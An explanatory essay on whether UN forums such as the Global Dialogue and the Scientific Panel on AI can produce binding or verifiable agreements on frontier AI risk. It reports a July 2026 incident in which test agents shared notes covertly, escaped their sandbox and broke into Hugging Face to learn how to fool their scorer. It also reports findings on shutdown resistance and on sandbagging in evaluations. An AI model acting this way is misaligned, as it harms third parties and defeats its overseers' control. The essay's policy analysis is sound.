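# Can UN multi-stakeholder dialogue produce agreements on frontier AI safety?

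## The UN's digital forums and what an agreement on frontier AI would be

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting on how to govern artificial intelligence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN has scheduled a second session for New York in May 2027. It belongs to a series of UN bodies and meetings on digital technology that began in 2018. Diplomats use the term "multi-stakeholder dialogue" for meetings where companies, researchers and civil society groups speak alongside governments, regardless of who makes the decisions. In the UN's digital forums, governments still make the decisions, and so far these have mostly been about which body to set up next.

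Governments and researchers disagree about whether such a forum can lead to an agreement on the gravest risks from the most capable AI systems. Such an agreement would bind the states that join it, or at least let them check on each other.

### From the High-level Panel to the Global Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to get proposals for more "digital cooperation", the UN's name for joint work on connectivity, data, internet governance, online rights and digital skills. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired the Panel. Its 20 members served in their personal capacities (United Nations, 2020), so none of them spoke for a government or a firm. The Panel could only advise. Under the terms of reference on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's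 annual meeting on internet policy, it was to contribute to public debate and support states in their own consultations.

The Panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. One of its eleven recommendations, 3C, was about AI. The Panel wanted autonomous systems designed so that people could explain the systems' decisions and answer for their use. It also wanted audits and certification schemes to check these systems against engineering and ethical standards. It wrote that "life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines", an early example of what campaigners now call a red line, a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright.

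The Panel also offered three models for governing digital technology globally:

- An "Internet Governance Forum Plus" would keep the existing annual forum and strengthen it.
- A "distributed co-governance architecture" would let networks of interested parties draft norms topic by topic, and leave adoption and enforcement to whichever authorities had the power.
- A "digital commons architecture" would treat digital technology somewhat as states treat the high seas or outer space, with separate tracks of discussion feeding an annual meeting.

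Guterres replied to the Panel in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which he issued on 11 June 2020. He saw momentum behind the strengthened Forum, though some participants wanted to keep examining the other two models. The improved Forum would have a high-level body, a narrower agenda and a segment for ministers, but it would still leave rule-making to other bodies, to which it would "relay" its recommendations.

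Guterres counted more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles worldwide but no common platform to bring them together. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums. The dangers he named in the United Nations Roadmap were autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the abuse of facial recognition. He recalled that the General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, dealt with the discovery of atomic energy, but his own proposals were much milder than atomic inspection. He planned a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI. He also suggested a broad statement on digital trust and security that all member states would endorse first and that companies and civil society could endorse afterwards. He wanted companies involved from the beginning, "while Governments remain at the centre".

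He appointed the advisory body more than three years later, in October 2023. It published its final report in September 2024. On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue.

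States needed another eleven months to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue. The Scientific Panel's 40 experts assess evidence in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. States confined both to non-military AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which diplomats call consensus. A text passes this way if no state objects, so a single state can block it.

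The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. At the launch, Guterres spoke of a space where governments, industry and civil society could "advance common solutions together", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). The first full session in Geneva came eight years after he convened the High-level Panel.

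### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier system becomes ordinary within a year or two, so an agreement that named particular models would soon cover the wrong ones. Only a few companies build frontier systems. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the two chairs of the 2026 Dialogue, said in a UN interview that their developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", meaning the United States and China (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

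Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from these systems. Its two main sources are people using AI to make or deploy weapons and humans losing control of the AI systems themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said in the same interview that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

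Misuse is easier to picture than loss of control. For years, people who worried about loss of control argued mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026 a case occurred outside the laboratory, although it was too small to be called catastrophic.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a long task on its own) receives a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data as proof of success. OpenAI ran the agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. To see the models' full ability, it had also switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products.

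Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

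On 8 July, the day after the Geneva Dialogue closed, agents began reaching the public internet through a flaw in the same server. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. No human had told them to attack anyone, and some wrote in their reasoning that the target was probably outside their task before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden string. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

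There are limits to what this incident proves. The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took four private code repositories and a small amount of internal data. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour, which is plausible, but the company is assessing its own safeguards. The three independent researchers spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data it supplied, gave it the right to redact non-public information, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text. Hugging Face itself disclosed the break-in, so there is evidence of it besides OpenAI's word, but the explanation of why the agents did it depends on OpenAI's records.

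OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right. It shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days without noticing, though not that agents can cause mass harm.

For anyone drafting an international agreement, the dates matter at least as much as the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in had ended. Yet a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and security staff had found the board again on 27 June and let the test continue. The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a foreign government that monitored only released products would have missed it. A government that relied on OpenAI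 to report would have had to wait until the company itself understood what had happened.

### Four possible results of talks

People use the word "agreement" for very different documents. Hardly anyone opposes the general idea of a ban on AI help in making biological weapons, for example, but its terms are harder to agree on. "Help" could mean a textbook account of how a virus spreads or hour-by-hour advice to someone whose experiment has failed. The duty to comply could fall on the state, the company that trains the model, or the person who downloads a model whose files are public. Somebody also has to judge whether they have complied. UN talks could end in any of four kinds of text, which differ mainly in how many of these questions the negotiators have to settle.

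The least demanding is a Co-Chairs' summary, an account of a meeting that its two chairs issue on their own authority, without states agreeing to it. On biological weapons it might read: "Many participants called for safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological weapons; some cautioned against restricting research." That sentence would show that the idea has support, and perhaps roughly how much, but a government that dislikes the idea need not oppose the sentence because it commits the government to nothing. Resolution 79/325 requires a Co-Chairs' summary after each Global Dialogue.

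A political declaration is a statement that governments themselves endorse. It might read, "We affirm that AI systems should not assist anyone in making biological weapons, and we encourage developers to test for this before release." Guterres's proposed statement on digital trust and security would have been a text of this type. The "common understandings" expected from the 2027 Dialogue, which are non-binding points of agreement that the session's chairs are to seek from governments, would come close to one. A state that ignores a declaration breaks no law. The declaration still has some value, because the state may be embarrassed and later negotiators can quote the text to it. But if the declaration has to pass by consensus, governments will probably leave "assist" undefined, because any definition gives some state a reason to object.

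A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates legal obligations for the states that accept it. Its text says that states "shall" do something, rather than "encourage" them to do it. Each party would have to pass a law forbidding companies on its territory to offer a model that gives specified kinds of help, and punish breaches. The treaty would also need definitions, a rule on how many states must join before it takes effect, and terms for leaving. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to help anyone make biological weapons, so the new part would be what they must require of AI developers. A treaty without inspections would go little further than this, with each government reporting to the others on its own compliance.

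A treaty with inspection would contain all of that and a second set of provisions, probably longer than the first. States would have to declare which models and data centres fall under the rule. Inspectors would need access to the models, an agreed set of test questions, and a threshold above which an answer counts as forbidden help. Negotiators would have to decide how inspectors protect company secrets and how they keep the test questions from becoming a guide for weapon-makers. They would also have to decide who rules on a suspected breach and how quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has its own inspectorate in The Hague, is the best-known treaty of this kind.

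### Why binding and verifiable are separate properties

An agreement is verifiable if its parties can detect important violations in time to respond, and binding if it obliges them to comply. The two properties often occur together, but a treaty can be binding without being verifiable, and states can verify compliance with an agreement that isn't binding.

The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectorate, while a non-binding agreement can still lead to inspections. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was a political commitment and not a treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and nearly all the states of Europe agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to admit foreign inspectors at short notice. The inspections took place.

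Applied to the biological weapons rule, the two properties give four combinations.

| | Others could not detect a serious breach in time | Others could detect a serious breach in time |
|---|---|---|
| Political pledge | States declare that AI should not help anyone make biological weapons, and leave it at that | States make the same pledge and let each other's experts test every frontier model, with no legal duty to do so |
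| Legal duty | A treaty bans such help, and each state reports on its own companies | A treaty bans such help, and inspectors may test any frontier model, including those a company keeps for internal use |

Inspection and verification are not quite the same either. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, had no inspectors because states could detect such explosions from a distance with their own instruments. Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. If a treaty had let them test only released models, they could have done their job perfectly in July 2026 and still missed the unreleased prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

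The combination a state should want depends on what it fears. If it worries that other governments have never thought about the problem, a declaration may prompt them to act. If it worries that a rival will cheat for advantage, a legal duty that no one can check offers little reassurance, and an informal arrangement with good access could be worth more. All 193 UN members could join any of these agreements, or a few states chosen for their capability or shared views could make a small-group agreement outside the universal bodies.

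There are three main views on how to proceed. Some people argue that governments should start negotiating binding limits at the UN now, beginning with a few red lines, because AI harms cross borders and only the UN gives every affected country a voice. Others argue that the UN should first use the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to build a shared understanding of the risks, because states will not accept limits on dangers they still disagree about. A third group would begin with the few states that build frontier AI, above all the United States and China, because no agreement can work without them and a small group can settle terms that all 193 UN member states could not agree on by consensus.

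## The case for negotiating binding limits at the UN

People who want UN treaty talks to start now argue that harm from frontier AI can reach any country, and that rules a few states write for everyone lack legitimacy and leave gaps. They also argue that companies break voluntary promises under competitive pressure, and that only the UN already has every state as a member. If all four claims hold, the world needs limits that are both binding and universal, and the UN is the obvious place to negotiate them.

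### The four premises

The members of the UN Security Council face a threat that none of them "can contain alone", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). AI could harm people in any country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only an internet connection, which also leads to servers in nearly every country, and a virus engineered with an AI model's help could spread without one. But most frontier developers are in two countries, whose governments could stop much of the danger at its source. The shared threat therefore gives every state a reason to be heard, but it doesn't show that every state has to sign an agreement. The argument for including every state gets stronger as capability spreads, because once anyone can download a model of a given power, it can be run in any country outside the agreement.

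The objection to rules made by a few is both moral and practical. Morally, the problem is that a small group in a handful of countries now makes decisions about a technology that could harm everybody. Bengio argues that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, partly agrees. He told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

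Companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and governments that want the investment may relax their rules to attract them. Guterres warned of this race to the bottom in November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Frontier developers are probably less mobile than most software firms because they depend on enormous data centres, but a rival that stays outside the rules doesn't have to move. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this point against a plan by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The international half of his plan relied on a coalition of democracies. If the risks are as large as Amodei says, the Institute argues, governance must also cover countries outside that coalition. It wants the General Assembly to open a process on verifying frontier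 AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting testing and reporting standards.

The case for law over voluntary promises rests on a familiar argument from economics. Even if every company would prefer that all of them slow down, each does better by carrying on while the others slow, and each fears being the only one to stop. Unlike a promise, a law that covers all of them changes this. AI companies describe their own position in these terms. Bengio replied in the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. But he added that nobody should count on it, so he also favors legal rules.

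The promises made so far give the premise a good deal of support. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies pledged to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and each then wrote its own. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to halt development above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration organised by French President Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign.

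Companies sometimes keep voluntary promises even when doing so costs them money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Although the pressure came from a customer and not a competitor, the example is a reason to claim only that voluntary promises are unreliable and that outsiders can't tell in advance which ones will hold.

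The UN has a much wider membership than the Paris Call, which six countries signed at the start. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, and suggested that access to markets should depend on accepting the call's principles. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories, but both are in the UN, along with every country that has no AI industry. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it opposed new global structures for AI. Universal membership makes a universal agreement possible, but it is much less clear that it makes one likely. Of the four premises, this one supports the conclusion least.

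### What Guterres asks for

Guterres is the best-known advocate of UN rules on AI, but he has asked for a legally binding treaty only on autonomous weapons. In September 2025 he called for a ban by 2026 on weapons that kill without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 24 November 2026 he was still urging states to launch the negotiations, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Those talks would happen outside the Global Dialogue, which is only allowed to discuss non-military AI.

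For frontier AI, Guterres uses the term "framework". On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, he asked states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish it within a year and to put independent oversight in place. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks.

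A framework could be a treaty or a set of guidelines. Guterres compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where regulators can ground a plane or close a plant, so he presumably wants a framework with legal force. But he leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for one.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was milder still. According to Xinhua, it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

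### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The clearest demand for binding limits comes from outside government. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual session. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), 11 former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask governments to agree on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

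The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, because it wants scientists and diplomats to define them. It gives examples of two kinds. Some would forbid uses of AI, such as handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. Others would forbid building or deploying systems that behave in certain ways:

- systems that help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
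- systems that people cannot switch off at once if they lose control of them
- cyber-attack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, if a developer releases them without control.

The wording of a red line matters a great deal. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the worst publicly documented loss of control so far, yet it might not have crossed the red line on cyber attacks. OpenAI did not release the agents, which escaped from an internal test, and a website that hosts AI models is arguably not critical infrastructure.

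Under the campaign's list of next steps, governments would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the Geneva Dialogue would set out a fuller list in an outcome document in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. So even if everything had gone to plan, treaty talks would only have been starting when the campaign's headline demand called for a finished agreement with enforcement. The campaign also does not insist on the UN, since it would accept talks launched by a group of willing states.

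States will almost certainly miss the deadline. Five weeks before it, Guterres was asking them to begin discussions. The Geneva Dialogue could not produce the document the campaign wanted, because its rules provide only for a Co-Chairs' summary. By July 2026 the campaign had talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. It says the same six topics came up at every workshop: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and child safety. This is mildly encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to agree that some are needed, and sharing a list of topics is still far from agreeing on a text.

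Political interest has nevertheless grown. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

### What Bengio and Amodei told the Security Council

Two days after that appeal, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio and Amodei both warned of catastrophe there and asked for international agreements, but their proposals differ a great deal.

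Bengio wants states to agree that no company or country should develop a system "that could cause large-scale harm". A developer would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft. Developers would report all security incidents, using a common definition, and carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to scrutinize them.

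Bengio's proposal would require developers to show that a model is safe before they start training it, whereas under most product rules a regulator must show that something is dangerous before it can act. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier statement by scientists, also put the burden on developers and said that rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs might count as proof. But Bengio has said that science cannot offer such a guarantee, so regulators who applied his standard strictly today would have to refuse a licence for the next generation of frontier models. He may well think that is the right result. He did not say whether one treaty or several should contain these duties, or whether national or international officials would issue the licences.

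Amodei asked for less. He wanted states to do four things: ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, test models against shared standards, strengthen the systems for evaluating and verifying them, and set up international channels for reporting serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Only the first is a prohibition, and it applies to what people do with a model. The other three would give governments more information about frontier models. Amodei did not propose licences or proof of safety before training, and a company could meet all four requests while training any model it liked. It would be wrong to count him as a supporter of a general treaty on frontier AI.

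He also has a commercial interest in common standards. Anthropic competes with the companies they would bind, and it already tests its models, so the standards might burden it less than others. On the other hand, Stanciuc noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' real systems during tests, and an international reporting rule would cover such embarrassing incidents. For supporters of a treaty, his testimony matters mainly because the head of a frontier company and one of its sternest critics both want states to agree on common reporting of incidents and on independent ways to judge what a model can do.

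### An international AI agency

Someone would have to run the tests and receive the reports. The UN's expert advisory body on AI, which Guterres appointed in 2023, considered whether this called for a new international agency. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it decided against recommending one for the time being. It said large international institutions were hard to build and preferred a light network that could adapt as the technology changed. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. The first two became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

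The advisory body did leave the question open. It wrote that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It was thinking of how states had created regimes to limit the spread of weapons as those weapons grew more powerful.

Supporters of a treaty can fairly say that things have moved in that direction. In 2026 an AI system broke out of a test and attacked another company, which had been only a hypothetical scenario in 2024. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* quotes Guterres telling the Bridgetown summit that the Scientific Panel's first report found safeguards were trailing capabilities. But "more serious" and "more concentrated" are matters of judgement, and a government that doesn't want an agency can always reply that the risks are not serious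 enough yet. Large institutions are also still difficult to build, which was the advisory body's reason for holding back.

### What a full treaty might contain

The Red Lines campaign outlines a treaty with three parts: a list of prohibitions, an auditable way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee the treaty. Each state would turn the prohibitions into national law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write the auditing methods and check systems from any company or country.

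*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews treaty proposals that others have published since 2023 and proposes a more specific design. The treaty would set a threshold for the total amount of computation used to train a model. Developers could carry on as they do now below that threshold, but would have to accept three kinds of audit above it. A model audit would look for dangerous abilities, an information security audit would check whether someone could steal the model, and a governance audit would check whether the people in charge of the company would find out about a problem and act on it.

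Under the proposed treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would oversee the audits. The network could order a developer to pause if it judged the risks unacceptable, but the treaty would not ban any system in advance.

Because the threshold applies to training rather than release, the treaty would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype if its training was large enough. A governance audit might also have caught the June decision to let the test continue.

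The computing threshold and the power to order a pause both look fragile. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models, and the parties would need a way to change it without renegotiating the treaty. The power to order a pause is an even harder problem, because the United States and China would have to let a group that includes foreign officials halt their leading companies' most valuable projects.

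### Too weak or too late

Critics of the UN route say a treaty acceptable to 193 states would be too vague to restrain anyone, and a stronger one would arrive years after the systems it was meant to control. States took eleven months just to agree on how a panel and a yearly meeting would work.

Supporters answer that states need not negotiate everything at once. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, argued at the launch of the Red Lines call that nations without a common plan for AI still have to agree on "what AI must never do" (reprinted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states. Rivals who disagree about nearly everything still share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would hurt them both, and the campaign cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties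 as proof that enemies can act on such an interest.

This answer works better for some red lines than others, and best for biological weapons. No government openly wants AI to help terrorists make a virus, states have already renounced such weapons by treaty, and even Amodei's short list includes this ban. Negotiators could first require every state to forbid such help in its own law, and add inspections later.

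It works less well for loss of control. The campaign's example on self-improvement bans only what happens "without explicit human authorization", so a company can comply by having its managers approve it. A stricter version would ban something the leading developers may badly want. The rule that people must be able to switch a system off has a different weakness, because people also need to know when they have a reason to do so. OpenAI, for example, did not notice suspicious activity until six days after its agents' attack had ended.

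A narrow ban would be quicker to negotiate than a general treaty, so the reply answers part of the complaint about time. It answers less of the complaint about weakness than its supporters tend to admit. The prohibitions that every state could accept soonest are mostly those that burden the leading developers least, and a strong ban on self-improvement would be among the last that the developers or their governments accepted.

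## The case for using the UN to build shared understanding first

States can negotiate a ban quickly only when they already agree on what it forbids, and they mostly lack that agreement on frontier AI. In February 2026, diplomats, UN officials, experts and company representatives met in New York to prepare for the first Dialogue. According to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they saw the lack of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and methods for evaluating models as a major gap. Even a ban on AI help with biological weapons would need all three.

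Some people therefore want the UN to fill this gap before anyone drafts a treaty. They think the UN should, for now, work towards common evidence, a common vocabulary and political agreement on which problems to address first. Binding rules may follow at the UN or elsewhere.

Agreement on priorities is a long way off. The consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government that puts capacity-building first is unlikely to spend years negotiating limits on models that it can neither build nor test.

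### What the UN would produce

The fullest version of the argument is in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. De Mooij pointed out that the G7, the OECD and a series of AI summits already discuss AI governance. The UN adds every country on formally equal terms, with companies and civil society taking part. De Mooij conceded that this inclusiveness also makes it hard for countries to get beyond the "lowest common denominator". The Red Lines campaign considers that a good place to start, but de Mooij worries that the UN will get stuck there.

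Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had already proposed what governments might negotiate: a single "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. These would be:

- a common framework for testing frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a plan to widen access to computing power and data
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
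- a mechanism to make national rules compatible
- a paper on how the many institutions working on AI should fit together.

Only the testing framework deals mainly with frontier safety. It would contain shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, which are much of the vocabulary a treaty would need. The package makes political sense because it would give a government that mainly wants computing power a reason to accept common tests. But the five other items also give every government more grounds to object.

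Others expect less of the UN. At a private meeting of researchers and officials in July 2026, one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was as conductor of an orchestra. Tanner and colleagues reported the remark without naming the speaker, as the meeting's rules required. This is only one person's opinion, but it differs from the Center's plan, in which Camelli and de Mooij propose a new negotiated framework. The speaker wanted the UN to coordinate existing institutions and not pursue new frameworks. National regulators or small groups of states would then write any binding rules, and the UN would have succeeded if they all used the same definitions.

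### The Scientific Panel

Both versions depend on the Scientific Panel for their evidence. The General Assembly voted to appoint the Panel's 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. They serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI, therefore hold a tenth of the seats. Bengio chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

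The Panel reviews existing research and presents its findings at each Dialogue. It publishes an annual report, and between reports it can issue thematic briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny. Camelli and de Mooij described a more powerful body that would validate safety data and define testing protocols. The Panel's mandate is to assess evidence, so someone else would probably have to write the tests in their first annex.

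Governments gave the Panel unusual freedom. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted more say in choosing the Panel's experts and a limited way for governments to guide its administration. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. By contrast, governments help choose the questions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) studies, review its drafts and approve its summaries line by line.

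The AI Panel can work quickly because it doesn't need governments to approve its text. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, while each IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. The AI Panel's work has no such approval, and this is a serious weakness for a strategy that relies on shared evidence.

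### What the Panel found

In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on topics ranging from farming to deepfakes. On safety, the Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, systems have broken their safety instructions to stop people from shutting them down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could allow a model to hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on the test.

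The Panel was just as concerned that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data companies choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The Panel warned that advanced systems may let novices do harm in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Companies that keep their weights private have more control, but the Panel judged even their safeguards insufficient.

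Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. This may be the best reason to build understanding first, because a government that can't assess a model can't judge whether a proposed limit is sensible or whether another state is respecting it.

Specialists already knew most of this, but experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel have now put their names to it. They did so as individuals, and none of them had to endorse every point.

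In September the Panel also supplied some vocabulary in its first thematic brief, which covered the attack on Hugging Face and came out two months after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The Panel identified three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal the system's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. It found all three in the July attack. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

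A treaty could borrow this definition, but negotiators would need to refine it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time if it had noticed them, so lawyers would disagree about whether a company in that position "cannot reliably" stop its agents.

The Panel does not recommend policies. Its mandate calls for work that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and according to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs said that recommendations would politicize its evidence. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. Two days after the Panel released its brief, Bengio asked the Security Council for licences and proof of safety before training. These were his own proposals, but a government that dislikes them may use them as a reason to distrust the Panel's evidence.

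### Doubts about its independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The Panel also had not published declarations of its members' interests. The declarations matter because four of the forty members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, by Oweke's count.

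Tucker and colleagues' criticisms of the Panel's method are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build on the report. The Panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they say it presented a "broad consensus" without explaining how it had settled disputes. They also say it criticised companies for evaluating themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from companies and people close to them. They asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the harms of existing systems, and noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

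They said that none of this is evidence of capture. They don't oppose the Panel either, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. They want the Panel to publish its method and its members' disagreements, and they want states and the UN Secretariat to set up a conflict-of-interest committee and pool the funding.

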